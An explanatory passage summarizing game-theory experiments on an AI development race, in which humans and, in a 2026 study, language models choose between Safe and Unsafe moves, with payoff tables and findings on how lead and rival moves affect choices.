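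The following table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, if both players make the same choice in every round.

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

Each player does better by matching the other, as in Roussel and colleagues' model when mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. At a maximum risk of 10%, a player does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival chooses.

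Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han also ran an analysis they had not planned in advance. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

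The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when first-round choices were left out. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again.

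A second prize would be easy to add to this game. If both players stick to one choice and the maximum risk is 60%, a second prize of about 27 would make Safe the better choice even against a rival who always chooses Unsafe. This assumes that setbacks don't affect the loser's prize and that tied players split both prizes.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and extended it to races with up to five players. The leader again received the whole prize of 100, or split it with anyone tied. The researchers varied the maximum risk, the number of players and the character a model was told to play, but not the loser's share.

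Before interpreting the models' choices, Pham and colleagues tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions about its rules, the current positions and the likely payoffs. Some models recalled the rules well but made mistakes when tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or relabelling the two options could change its later choices, even though the game was the same.

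Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could react quite differently to a rival's move or to falling behind. Adding players had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and instructions they tested. Until a model passes checks on such behavior, its choices are a poor guide to how companies would respond to a larger second reward.
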